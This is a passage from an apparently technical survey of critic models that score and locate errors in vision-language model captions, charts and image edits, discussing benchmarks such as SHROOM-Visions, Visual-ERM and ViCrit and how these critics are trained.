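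Cui and colleagues compared CAMScore with human ratings using Kendall's correlation, which is 100 when two rankings put every pair of captions in the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated. On 17,000 expert ratings of captions for photographs, CAMScore reached 55.6. CLIPScore, which compares the caption's CLIP embedding directly with the image's, reached 51.2, and an improved version called PAC-S reached 54.3. CAMScore's lead over PAC-S is small, and some of it may come from training on human ratings, which the other two don't use.

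CAMScore's accuracy depends more on the CLIP comparison than on its other two levels. Removing the CLIP comparison lowered the correlation by 12.1 points, compared with 4.2 for the object level and 1.5 for the pixel level. CLIP-type scores perform badly on charts, but that matters less for short captions of photographs, where the critic usually checks whether the caption describes the right scene.

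CAMScore is less reliable on images that aren't photographs. For a drawing of sweets, people scored "A doodle of various sweets" 0.89 and "A photo of various sweets" 0.42, but CAMScore scored the photo caption higher, 0.58 to 0.52. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the object detector, which works less well on drawings and recognizes only a limited set of categories.

### Training with the drawing: CycleCap

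Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026), in *CycleCap*, use the same idea to train the model that writes the captions. Their score is

$$R = \text{Sim}(x, G(F(x)))$$

where $F$ is the VLM that turns the source image $x$ into a caption, $G$ is the text-to-image model that draws it, and Sim is DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look and how similar their content is. The VLM writes eight captions for each image, and training makes the captions with above-average scores more likely. The text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 3, stays frozen. The method needs no human captions, only images, in this case about 83,000 photographs from MSCOCO.

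They trained four VLMs this way and tested them on four benchmarks. CompreCap measures how well a caption covers an image's objects, their attributes and their relations. CAPability checks nine aspects, including counts, colours and text. In CapsBench, a language model answers questions about the image using only the caption. MMHal contains 96 difficult questions about images. Each answer is scored from 0 to 6, and hallucinations get low scores.

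| VLM | CompreCap | CAPability | CapsBench | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 60.2 → 62.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 | 71.9 → 73.4 | 3.29 → 3.36 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 59.4 → 62.1 | 69.2 → 71.0 | 69.7 → 72.1 | 3.63 → 3.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 59.2 → 62.4 | 68.7 → 71.5 | 69.5 → 73.6 | 3.78 → 4.09 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.7 → 63.1 | 70.5 → 73.0 | 74.2 → 76.4 | 3.85 → 4.02 |

The gains are modest but appear in every cell. The largest model's CAPability score rose from 60.7 to 65.1 for object counts and from 74.4 to 80.2 for style. Both strongly affect a text-to-image model's output, so it makes sense that these scores improved.

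Longer captions could explain some of this, since they cover more of the image. Krestenitis and colleagues argue against that because caption lengths on CompreCap stayed about the same. This is true for the two Qwen2-VL models, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B's captions grew from 176 to 199 tokens, so length may well have contributed to its gains, which were the largest on all four benchmarks.

The choice of similarity measure matters more than the paper's claim of robustness suggests. With LPIPS, which focuses on visual structure, the 2-billion-parameter model's CapsBench score fell from 69.7 to 64.1. CLIP raised it to 71.2 and DreamSim to 72.1. But CLIP did better than DreamSim on MMHal (3.94 against 3.71), so even the better measures reward different captions.

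### Caption errors and drawing errors

The text-to-image model can make a correct caption look wrong or hide a caption's omission. If a caption correctly says "three apples" and the model draws four, the difference from the source image is a false alarm. If a caption leaves out the fork next to a plate of food, the model may draw one anyway because forks are common in such pictures, and the comparison won't reveal the omission.

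Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*, give some idea of where this matters most. They ask a VLM benchmark questions about the drawing and use its performance as the caption's score. They then compare this with its performance on the original image. Even with the best captioning model for each type of task, performance on the drawings was lower:

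| Task | Points lost with the drawing |
|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 3.3 |
| General questions | 4.7 |
| Locating objects | 13.3 |
| Reading text | 20.0 |

Captions often leave out exact wording and positions, which would explain part of the large losses. But text-to-image models also garble text, and they can shift or mirror a layout that the caption describes correctly. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. Tang and colleagues also point out that a drawing can be simpler than the photograph and so easier to answer questions about, which could raise a caption's score for leaving out clutter. They haven't yet compared their scores with human ratings of the captions.

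One proposed control is to ask the same questions using only the caption's text. If a language model can answer "How many apples are there?" from the caption but the VLM gets it wrong from the drawing, the caption probably isn't at fault. CapsBench already uses only the text, so CycleCap's gains there can't come from test-time drawings that make its captions look better than they are.

Krestenitis and colleagues fixed the text-to-image model's random seed for each image, which reduces the role of luck when comparing captions but doesn't correct systematic mistakes. They also trained the 2-billion-parameter model with FLUX.1-schnell instead of Stable Diffusion 3, and the results were almost the same (62.1 on CompreCap with both, and 72.2 against 72.1 on CapsBench). The gains therefore don't seem to depend on one particular text-to-image model, although both models could share a weakness such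 as poor counting.

These controls don't help much in judging a single caption. An average over thousands of images can improve a VLM even when many individual scores are wrong, but the score for one caption mixes two models' errors. Checking the caption's claims directly seems better, and the drawing could be used as an extra check for omissions.

### Edited images

An image editor receives a source image and an instruction, such as "make the car blue", and returns a new image. The critic has to check that the car is now blue and that everything else has stayed the same. It needs both checks because an editor could pass the first by drawing an entirely new scene with a blue car, and the second by returning the source image unchanged.

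*Edit-GRPO* (2026) uses a VLM to score how well the edit follows the instruction. To check preservation, it masks out the edited area and compares the rest with the source image using pixel differences, structural similarity (SSIM) and LPIPS. This should catch small unwanted changes, but some changes outside the mask are necessary. If an edit turns a car blue and the car stands on a wet road, its reflection should turn blue too, and a pixel comparison would penalise that unless the mask covered the reflection.

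*SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026) instead uses a VLM to label the training data for its critic. For each edited region, the VLM gives one score from 0 to 25 for success and another for how little the edit changed beyond what was necessary. It scores the background separately. If the edit was meant to recolor a red car, the separate scores show whether it failed because the car is still red or because the building behind it lost a window.

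*PreserveReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on preservation, where small changes to a face or a texture are easy to miss. Its critic receives the instruction and the full source and edited images, writes its reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 25. During training, the critic also learns from two versions of itself that receive extra evidence. One gets close-up crops of the same regions before and after the edit. The other gets the crops and the full images, so it can judge whether a change was part of the request.

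They tested critics on pairs of edits for which people had rated the preservation. A critic is right about a pair if it gives the higher score to the edit that people rated higher:

| Critic | Accuracy on EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.8% |
| EditScore-7B | 59.1% |
| PreserveReward-9B | 80.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.7% |
| PreserveReward-27B | 84.7% |

Qwen3.5-9B scored below the 50% that guessing would give on pairs with a clear winner. A likely reason is that it often gives both edits the same score, which counts as wrong unless people also rated them equally. PreserveReward-9B started as this model, so the training made a very large difference. The larger version scored 84.6% on the preservation part of a newer test set from *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), compared with 79.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

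It is less clear why the extra evidence helps. The paper's explanation is that crops reveal changes in texture and identity, while the full pictures help with counts and layout. But when the researchers trained with only one kind of evidence, the results were roughly the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The crops alone did better on edits that rearrange the scene (78.2% against 75.0%), and the crops with the full pictures did better on changes of appearance (78.5% against 72.5%).

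## The error categories critics report

Many critics attach a category to each error, such as "miscount" or "invention". The category suggests how to repair the error. Changing a number fixes a miscount, but an invented object usually has to be deleted, along with whatever else the text claims about it. Categories also let developers weight errors differently, for example treating a misread dose on a medicine label as worse than a wrong shade of blue. Developers can also measure the critic's accuracy on each type of error, since an overall score can hide large differences. The best systems in SHROOM-Visions, the competition on marking wrong words, reach an F1 of about 0.6 on miscounts and 0.3 on inventions.

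### Categories for descriptions

The SHROOM-Visions competition has five error categories, which come from its dataset, SHEEP. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset and the instructions for annotators.

| Category | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The image doesn't contain the thing at all | "a dog nearby", with no dog in the picture |
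| Mischaracterization | The thing is there, but the description of it is wrong | A green shirt that is really blue, or a cup "on the table" that someone is holding |
| Misreading ("OCR problem") | The answer gets visible text wrong | "SHOP" for a sign that reads "STOP" |
| Miscounting | The quantity is wrong | "three people" when the image shows two |
| Other | Nothing else fits | Mathematical symbols on a protest banner, according to two of three annotators |

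The instructions specify which category to use for some errors that could fit more than one. A number misread from a sign is a misreading, not a miscount, and a quotation from a sign that doesn't exist is an invention.

An older scheme divides errors into objects, attributes and relationships. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) uses it in training a VLM to hallucinate less. The work starts from 16,143 answers that earlier researchers had annotated, 7,643 of which contain hallucinations. An annotation can include a category, the incorrect text, a reason and a severity score from 1 (minor) to 3 (major).

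To compare the schemes, suppose a photograph shows a man in a blue shirt standing beside a van marked "FRESH FISH", with two crates and a bicycle on the ground. A generator is asked to describe the man, the vehicle and everything on the ground, and it writes, "A man in a green shirt sits inside a bus marked FRESH DISH. On the ground are three crates and a dog."

| Wrong text | Image | SHROOM-Visions | Object, attribute, relationship |
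|---|---|---|---|
| "green" | Blue | Mischaracterization | Attribute |
| "sits inside" | Stands beside | Mischaracterization | Relationship |
| "bus" | Van | Mischaracterization | Object |
| "DISH" | "FISH" | Misreading | Probably attribute |
| "three" | Two | Miscounting | Attribute or object |
| "a dog" | No dog | Invention | Object |
| (nothing) | Bicycle | No category | No category |

The SHROOM-Visions category "mischaracterization" covers errors from all three categories of the older scheme, while the older scheme's "object" category covers both the bus and the dog. A program therefore can't reliably convert reports from one scheme to the other. The SHROOM-Visions scheme seems more useful for correcting text because it separates the bus error, where the word needs replacing, from the dog error, where the phrase needs deleting. The older scheme also has no obvious place for the miscount,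 which could be a wrong attribute of the group of crates or an extra crate.

The SHROOM-Visions categories overlap too. Under the instructions, "red bus" is an invention if no bus is visible, and calling a van a "bus" is a mischaracterization. If the picture contains a van but no bus, the annotator has to decide whether "red bus" refers to the van.

In one of the dataset's printed examples, a VLM was asked in French what the black sheep was doing, and answered that it was grazing. All three annotators labelled the error "invention" and included the words for "black sheep" in what they marked, whereas Gemma 3, a VLM that had labelled the answer beforehand, chose "mischaracterization". The annotators disagreed about the extent of the error, with one marking the entire answer and another marking four separate phrases.

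### Omissions and chart errors

Neither scheme for descriptions has a category for the missing bicycle. Mickus and colleagues say they focus on "correctness rather than coverage", which makes annotation easier because annotators don't have to decide what the answer should have included. The drawback, as with CHAIR, is that a generator can do better by writing less. For example, "There are some crates on the ground" would be reported as having no errors.

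Schemes for redrawn charts can include omissions. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PlotGen-Bench*, test how well VLMs write code for 710 plots, and sort the errors in the renderings into six types. For a bar chart of monthly sales, these might be:

| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Chart type | The rendering is a line chart |
| Position alignment | The legend covers some of the bars |
| Colour and style | The bars are gold instead of blue |
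| Scale and size | The vertical axis runs to 200 instead of 100 |
| Missing element | The rendering has no bar for March |
| Incorrect element | The bar for March has the label "May" |

The main problems in GPT-5's renderings included missing elements, colour and style, and the positions of elements. This gives some reason to think the schemes for descriptions leave out a lot, although a description doesn't have to be as complete as a copy of a chart. Zhao and colleagues separately classify code that fails to run, by the type of Python error.

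Liu and colleagues made some of the training data for Visual-ERM, a critic that lists differences between two pictures, by having VLMs insert errors from four broad categories: structure, data, text and style. In a table, a wrong header hierarchy is a structure error and a wrong number is a data error. SVG drawings depend more on shapes and styling than on text, so the proportion of errors in each category is probably different for them.

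The annotated three-dimensional bar chart from the previous section shows how these families differ from the six types. Both schemes treat the missing colours as a style problem. Visual-ERM classes the bars that peak at 90 instead of 120 as a data error. PlotGen-Bench has no category for data, so the same bars could be "scale and size" or "incorrect element". Visual-ERM classes the unwanted axis labels as a text error. PlotGen-Bench has a type for missing elements but none for extra ones, so the axis labels would probably be "incorrect element". Someone who needs the numbers from a chart would learn more from the category "data".

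### How people annotated the dataset

SHEEP contains 20,000 answers, divided equally between Chinese, English, French and Italian. The images and questions come from two collections that tend to provoke mistakes. HaloQuest has confusing pictures and questions with false premises, and VISaGE has pictures of objects with unusual features, such as three-legged cats.

Five VLMs wrote 18,400 of the answers. Mickus and colleagues chose half of these at random and the other half using Gemma 3, which predicted an error type for each answer so that they could balance the types. It seldom predicted misreadings or miscounts, so they kept every answer where it did. The remaining 1,600 answers contain deliberate errors. People wrote 400 of them, aiming for one type of error in each, and then corrected machine translations of those 400 into the other three languages.

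Three people from a pool of 11 or 12 per language annotated each answer. They were instructed to mark the fewest characters that someone would have to change or delete to correct the answer, and to give each error its own span and category. Claims that nobody could verify from the image also count as hallucinations, such as "This is a beach in Thailand" for an ordinary tropical beach. "A street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Annotators leave hedges like "it looks like" unmarked, but still judge the claim that follows.

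The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance:

| Question | Random answers | Chosen with Gemma 3 | Deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer contain a hallucination? | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Which category, if all annotators found one? | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The two rows use slightly different versions of alpha, so they are hard to compare. Both show only moderate agreement, even on deliberate errors. Annotators didn't mark some of these errors, and when they chose a different category from the one the writer intended, they mostly confused invention with mischaracterization.

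Annotators can disagree over categories, as they did with the protest banner mentioned earlier. The answer described "a fraction and an equation with a negative sign" in the Arabic writing. Two annotators labelled the phrase "other", and the third marked two pieces of it as misreadings. Both labels are defensible because the generator had probably mistaken letters for symbols, which isn't quite the same as misreading a word.

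### Finding an error and naming it

The competition gave its 27 teams about 15,100 annotated answers for training and tested them on 4,898 more. Vázquez and colleagues report that the best systems' scores, averaged over the four languages, were 0.58 for correlation with the annotators, 0.51 for overlap with their spans, and 0.46 for a second correlation that also requires the right category.

Marking nothing scores an average of about 0.19 on both correlations, because some answers contain no errors. The best systems beat this baseline by about 0.39 when categories didn't matter and 0.28 when they did, a drop of more than a quarter. Some systems lost much more. One English entry, from NSU TEAM, scored 0.46 without categories and 0.22 with them, dropping from tenth place to twentieth.

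Some of this gap comes from the scoring method. The second correlation is an average of separate correlations, one for each category that either the annotators or the system used. Suppose two annotators call a phrase an invention and the third calls it a mischaracterization. A critic that reports only an invention agrees with the majority, but it gets zero for mischaracterization, so its score for that answer can't exceed 0.5.

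The annotators also disagreed about categories. On the answers chosen with Gemma 3, the average overlap between two people's spans was 0.42 if the categories didn't have to match and 0.31 if they did, a similar drop of about a quarter. This is a different measure, but it suggests that unclear categories explain much of the gap.

Schwartz's detector was also better at finding errors than at naming them. Schwartz suggests that synthetic training data with the wrong mix of categories caused this. I don't find much support for that in the validation scores, where the gap between finding and naming errors was about 0.07 with or without the synthetic data.

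The differences between categories are large. The ranges below are for the four languages:

| Category | Best F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounting | 0.59–0.65 | 0.27–0.35 |
| Misreading | 0.51–0.54 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Mischaracterization | 0.32–0.35 | 0.11–0.14 |
| Invention | 0.29–0.34 | 0.11–0.14 |
| Other | 0.12–0.24 | 0.01–0.05 |

Invention and mischaracterization are the two categories that people confuse most, and a critic that mixes them up loses F1 on both. Their spans also tend to be harder to delimit than the span of a wrong number. The scores don't separate these two causes of low F1. "Other" collects unrelated errors, which may be why critics hardly learn to recognise it.

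The overall results also depend heavily on the deliberate errors. The top English system, TÜRKSAT's, had a correlation of 0.65 on answers with deliberate errors and 0.49 on randomly chosen answers. Marking nothing would have scored 0.01 on the first group and 0.30 on the second, because far more of the random answers were free of errors. TÜRKSAT's system achieved 64% of the possible improvement over marking nothing on the deliberate errors, but only 28% on the random answers. The 28% figure is probably a better guide to how such a critic would do on a generator's ordinary output.

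### Comparing severity scores

Visual-ERM and the data of Alqahtani and colleagues both grade errors from 1 to 3, but the grades mean different things. Visual-ERM grades chart errors by their consequences for a reader, such as whether someone would have to correct the chart before relying on it. Alqahtani and colleagues grade errors in a description from minor to major, and they caution that this is an annotation scale, not a calibrated measure of real-world risk.

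They also combine the scores differently. Liu and colleagues add up the severities, while Alqahtani and colleagues average them. An answer with one major error scores 3 by either method. Adding a minor error raises the total to 4 but lowers the average to 2, so averaging makes the worse answer look less severe. A total can overstate severity when the same error is counted twice, as happened with the wrong bar heights in the three-dimensional chart.

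Liu and colleagues tested severity scores by correlating each critic's total severity with the total in expert-checked labels. Visual-ERM's correlation was 0.61 for charts, 0.75 for tables and 0.60 for SVG drawings. Across all images, GPT-4o's correlation was almost as high as Visual-ERM's (0.57 against 0.58), but its F1 for finding individual errors was only 0.25, compared with 0.42. Two critics can therefore give similar totals while disagreeing about what is wrong. Correlation also ignores scale, so a critic that doubled every severity score would get the same result.

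Visual-ERM's overall figure of 0.58 is lower than its figure for any of the three kinds of picture, so it can't be an average of them. The researchers probably pooled all the pictures before calculating it. If so, a total of 6 for a table may not correspond to a total of 6 for a chart, even from the same critic. Comparing severities seems reasonably safe for one critic and one kind of picture, but a threshold chosen for one critic should be checked against examples before it is used for another.

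SHROOM-Visions has no severity scores, and the fraction of annotators who marked a span does not measure severity. In the banner example, the word "smiley" has the maximum fraction of 1, even though the question was about a different banner.

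## How critics are trained

Critics need many examples of labelled errors, and producing them takes a lot of work. Three annotators labelled each of the 20,000 answers in SHEEP, and they often disagreed. To build a benchmark of redrawn charts, tables and drawings, Liu and colleagues collected 4,500 pairs of pictures, had three strong models propose the errors, and kept 1,335 pairs after people checked the results. That is enough to test a critic, but training Visual-ERM took about 340,000 pairs.

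Developers therefore look for cheaper examples. They can insert an error into a correct output, so they know exactly where the error is. They can also collect outputs from a weak model, which makes many real mistakes, but they then have to find those mistakes, usually with a stronger model.

### Inserting errors into correct text

Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, inserted errors into short answers, sentences and captions about photographs. Their dataset has 155,953 texts, with labels that show which words are wrong and why. The procedure has four steps:

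1. They take a question about a photograph from GQA, a collection that also records which objects each photograph contains and how they relate.
2. They choose a plausible wrong answer. Many of these imitate known habits of VLMs, such as mixing up the properties of two objects. If a room has a glass window, the wrong answer for the shelf might be "glass shelf".
3. GPT-4 finds the place in a correct text about the same photograph where the answer belongs, and replaces the correct words or adds a phrase.
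4. GPT-4 checks the new text, with up to three attempts for each question.

The same idea works in specialist fields, for example to train a radiology fact-checker on reports with altered findings.

Some of the labels are wrong. When people checked 300 of the finished texts, the words marked as errors were correct in 9% of cases. If that rate is typical, about one label in eleven trains the critic to flag correct words.

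The mix of errors also depends on the method. When GPT-4 added errors to captions, it succeeded 57% of the time with objects but only 30% with relationships. Partly for this reason, the captions contain 24,037 object errors and only 9,192 relationship errors. This mix may have little to do with the errors generators make. HalLoc has no category for miscounts or misread text.

Park and colleagues used the data to train a small critic that gives each token four probabilities, for a wrong object, attribute, relationship and scene. On captions, its F1 was between 0.64 and 0.76, depending on the type of error. On short answers, its F1 for finding errors of any type was 0.95, but flagging every word would score just as well because 91% of the words in those answers are wrong. The captions are a better test, since only about 5% of their words are wrong.

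Another version of the critic also received the hidden states of InternVL, a larger VLM. It did worse on captions, with an F1 of 0.58 for objects and 0.37 for attributes. Park and colleagues suspect that these hidden states become less reliable in long texts. A simpler explanation might be that InternVL didn't write the errors, so its hidden states lack whatever traces its own mistakes would leave. If so, inserted errors are poor training data for a critic that reads the generator's hidden states.

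### Visual-ERM: inserted and natural errors together

Visual-ERM's training data combines both kinds of error. Liu and colleagues started with charts, tables and SVG drawings for which they had the correct code or markup, and made faulty versions in two ways:

- **Targeted edits.** GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open VLM, changed the correct code to introduce errors of chosen types. This guarantees some examples of every type.
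- **Natural errors.** Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, tried to write the code from the picture and made its own mistakes.

They rendered each faulty version, and GPT-5-mini listed the differences between the rendering and the source image. It did this even for the targeted edits, which makes sense because one change to the code can alter several things in the picture or have no visible effect.

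Two filters then removed doubtful labels. One discarded any reported error that referred to a region absent from the rendering, and the other discarded errors that conflicted with the structure of the correct code. The first filter could also discard real omissions, such as a missing legend, and the paper doesn't explain how it handles them. Neither filter can restore an error that the labeller overlooked, such as the second swap missing from the annotation of the geothermal table.

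Such gaps matter because the critic learns by imitation. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log f(a_t \mid x, \hat{x}, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the source image, $\hat{x}$ is the rendering, $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the labeller's list, and $f$ is the probability that the critic gives to that token. The critic becomes more likely to write what GPT-5-mini wrote. If GPT-5-mini tends to overlook swapped cells, training will push the critic to overlook them too.

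The method still worked well. These are the strict F1 scores for finding errors, from versions of the critic trained on different parts of the data:

| Training data | Charts | Tables | SVG drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 104,000 chart pairs | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 125,000 table pairs | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 111,000 SVG pairs | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

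Across all the pictures, the full version scored 0.42, compared with 0.30 for Qwen3-VL-235B and 0.33 for GPT-5.2. A critic trained only on charts does badly on tables, so a new kind of picture probably needs its own training examples. This casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' argument that the critic has learned general rules and should extend to new tasks such as checking user interfaces.

The comparison with GPT-5.2 may also make Visual-ERM look better than it is. Liu and colleagues say that GPT-5-mini plays no role in the evaluation, but it was one of the three models that proposed the benchmark's labels. For the main results, it also judged whether a reported error matched a labelled one. Replacing it as the judge hardly changed the scores (0.41 to 0.43). Its part in the labelling is a greater concern because, although people checked the labels, a critic trained on GPT-5-mini's lists could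 still gain an advantage by learning which differences that model includes and how it divides them up.

The natural errors in the critic's training data come from Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the generators that Liu and colleagues later train with the critic. At first, the training data therefore matches this generator's typical mistakes. As the generator improves, its remaining mistakes may look less like the ones in the data.

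### From inserted errors to natural ones

A critic that is good at finding inserted errors may be worse at finding natural ones. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, points out that making synthetic errors leaves patterns in the data, so scores on synthetic errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones. The clearest test would be to train a visual critic only on inserted errors and compare its scores on both kinds. Park and colleagues tested their critic only on HalLoc's own data, and Liu and colleagues didn't train separate critics on targeted edits and natural errors.

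Inserted errors seem to teach a critic something, but they may add little when a developer already has thousands of annotated natural errors. The evidence for this is indirect. VBackChecker, which learned largely from altered descriptions, caught most of the wrong descriptions that real models had written, but it also rejected many correct ones. Schwartz's synthetic errors hardly improved a detector that already had natural training data.

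A mismatch in categories could be part of the problem. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026) reports that in the English training data for SHROOM-Visions, 44.1% of the span labels are mischaracterizations and 40.4% are inventions. The other three categories make up the remaining 15.5%. If a developer inserted equal numbers of all five types, the critic might learn to predict far too many miscounts and misreadings. Schwartz suspected such a mismatch, though the validation scores gave little support for it.

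The competition's mix isn't entirely natural either, because its images are difficult and its error types were balanced. A generator describing ordinary photographs might produce yet another mix.

Scores on inserted errors can also make a critic look better than it is, as they did for TÜRKSAT's critic in the competition. But these scores may still be a fair way to compare critics. Vázquez and colleagues ranked detectors on human-written errors and on the outputs of different models. They report that the rankings on human-written errors agreed with the rankings on model outputs more closely than the rankings from different models' outputs agreed with each other.

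### ViCrit: one wrong phrase in 200 words

The critics above learn by copying labels. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a critic for good critiques it generates itself, which requires a reliable way to score them. For Critic-V (2024), an early VLM critic, GPT-4o inserted false details into answers, several VLMs wrote critiques, and the developers ranked the critiques by how well they identified those details. They used the rankings to pair better and worse critiques of the same answer, then trained the critic on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't require a separate reward model.

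Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ViCrit*, made the scoring much simpler. They started with 384,000 images and their detailed human-written captions, which average 196 words. GPT-4 picked a noun phrase of two to five words in each caption and replaced it with one that was visually similar but clearly wrong. In one example from the instructions, the words "Instructor Eastwood" on a game screen become "Instructor Westwood". This produced 875,000 pairs of images and altered captions. The model receives the image and the altered caption, writes out its reasoning, and has to name the wrong phrase. Its reward is

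$$r = 0.9\,r_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}}$$

where $r_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the answer matches the inserted phrase and 0 if it doesn't, and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the reasoning and answer are in the required format.

The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which, like CycleCap's training, makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If the model gives eight answers to the same question, all in the correct format, and two name the right phrase, those two each earn a reward of 1 and the other six each earn 0.1. The average is 0.325, so the right answers are 0.675 above it and the wrong ones are 0.225 below.

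This reward is hard to dispute because the developers know which words they changed, and a program only has to compare two strings. No judge rates the critique, so a persuasive but wrong explanation earns nothing extra. Guessing rarely works because there are about 200 words to choose from. If the model wrote a 200-word caption instead, someone would have to check dozens of claims to score it.

There are still some gaps:

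- Some of the original captions contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues corrected them for their test set but don't mention doing so for the training data. A critic that names a genuine mistake would get no credit for it.
- The answer may include extra words as long as they are copied from the caption, and the paper gives no limit. Copying out the whole caption would seem to earn full marks.
- Every caption has exactly one error. The critic never practises accepting a correct caption, which could lead to false alarms in real use.

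Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL this way:

| | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Altered phrases found in ViCrit-Bench | 21.9% → 35.6% | 42.4% → 43.0% |
| Captions with an invented object (CHAIR) | 28.0% → 25.2% | 26.4% → 21.0% |
| MMHal score (0 to 6) | 3.74 → 3.77 | 3.82 → 3.91 |
| Average of eight general benchmarks | 50.6 → 53.0 | 59.8 → 63.2 |

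Only the first row measures the model as a critic. ViCrit-Bench has 607 captions with errors inserted by people, so the larger model's improvement amounts to about four captions. The other rows measure the model's own captions and answers, which also improved. Scores rose even on problems unlike most of the training images. On MathVision, a test of mathematics problems with pictures, the larger model went from 35.2% to 40.1%.

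Ordinary training on captions reduces hallucinations about as much as training a model to find errors. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to write the original captions, the share of captions with an invented object fell to 25.5% for the smaller model and 21.6% for the larger one. But caption training did worse on general benchmarks, where the smaller model's average dropped to 48.4 and the larger one's rose only to 60.8. Searching for errors seems to teach a model something about examining an image that writing captions doesn't.

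As critics, both models got worse at some types of error:

| Type of error in ViCrit-Bench | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 12.5% → 38.8% | 26.3% → 40.0% |
| Colour | 23.8% → 46.3% | 36.3% → 48.8% |
| Position | 9.9% → 6.2% | 28.4% → 17.3% |
| Text in the image | 45.6% → 21.5% | 54.4% → 25.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to an imbalance in the training data. This is plausible for positions, since GPT-4 changed only noun phrases, which usually don't include words like "to the left of". It is less convincing for text, because GPT-4's instructions were to choose text in the image more often. It is hard to tell what caused the losses without the number of training errors of each type.

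### LLaVA-Critic-R1: judging and answering

LLaVA-Critic-R1, a later project with the same lead author, tested more thoroughly whether training a model as a critic improves the model's own answers. Wang and colleagues used about 40,000 examples, each with an image, a question, two responses from different VLMs, and a label for the better response or a tie. People wrote some labels and GPT models wrote the others. The reward again weights the right choice at 0.9 and the format at 0.1.

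These labels are easier to dispute than ViCrit's because they record an opinion, which may depend on style or helpfulness as well as accuracy. A critic that guesses between two responses will also often be right, and the label doesn't identify the error.

The original data included explanations written by GPT, which Wang and colleagues removed so that the model would have to generate its own reasoning. This seems to have helped. Models fine-tuned to imitate the explanations averaged at most 62.5 on two benchmarks for judging, barely above the original model's 61.3, while reinforcement learning on the labels alone reached 68.1. Imitation helped Visual-ERM far more, perhaps because its base model could hardly list differences between pictures before training.

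The critic's own answers improved as well. Its average score over 24 benchmarks, including the two for judging, rose from 54.3 to 57.4, a relative gain of 5.7%, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. Without the judging benchmarks, the average rose almost as much, from 53.4 to 56.4.

Some of this could come from learning to reason before answering, which the format reward encourages. To check, Wang and colleagues trained another model with only the format reward:

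| Benchmarks | Original model | Format reward only | Full critic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and general questions | 58.6 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Reasoning about images | 42.1 | 43.9 | 45.8 |
| Charts | 73.3 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| Reasoning about video | 46.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 |

The format accounts for about half of the gain in reasoning but none of the gain in perception or charts. Those gains must come from the judging examples. Wang and colleagues argue that comparing two responses with an image makes the model check for hallucinated content, which improves its perception. The experiment is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't show how often the model chose a response because it had detected a hallucination.

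They also compared critic training with training on 70,000 ordinary questions, and tried several ways of combining the two:

| Training | Answering (22 benchmarks) | Judging (2 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 61.3 |
| Judging only | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Answering only | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Both, mixed together | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| Judging, then answering | 56.5 | 62.9 |
| Answering, then judging | 57.5 | 64.9 |

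Training a model to judge answers improved its own answers almost as much as training it to answer, and took fewer examples. Training it to answer, however, made it a worse judge. One model can therefore fill both roles, and the best order is to train it on answering first and judging second. A developer who only wants the best critic is better off training one only on judging, because that model scored more than three points higher as a critic. During critic training, the quality of the model's answers peaked after about 350 steps and then declined.

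PhyCritic (2026) is a critic for questions about physical situations, such as a robot handling objects. It first answers the question itself, then uses that answer as a reference when it judges other models' responses.

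## Errors that critics miss

Even well-trained critics accept many wrong answers. Sometimes the critic can't make out the relevant detail in the image. At other times it would describe the detail correctly if asked, but it still accepts an answer that gets it wrong. A better prompt can help a critic use the details it can see, but it won't do much for those it can't.

### One inserted error at a time

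Khan and colleagues measured missed errors by inserting mistakes into good answers. Their benchmark, FOCUS, starts from 600 questions and requests about images. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each one and then rewrote its answer to introduce a chosen kind of error. For example, "The chef holds a knife" might become "The chef holds a cleaver". People compared every altered answer with the original and removed changes that were nonsensical or too obvious.

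FOCUS also includes images generated from text prompts. Altogether it has 4,089 altered outputs, covering 40 kinds of change. About 3,100 of the outputs contain a real error, including 1,253 text answers about an image. The rest have harmless changes, such as paraphrases, to test for false alarms.

Four VLMs acted as critics, and each judged the answers in three ways:

- **Scoring one answer.** The critic misses an error if it gives the altered answer the same score as the original.
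- **Choosing between two answers.** The critic receives the original and the altered answer, and misses the error if it doesn't choose the original. It judges each pair in both orders.
- **Scoring with a reference.** The critic receives the original as a model answer, and misses the error if it gives the altered answer full marks.

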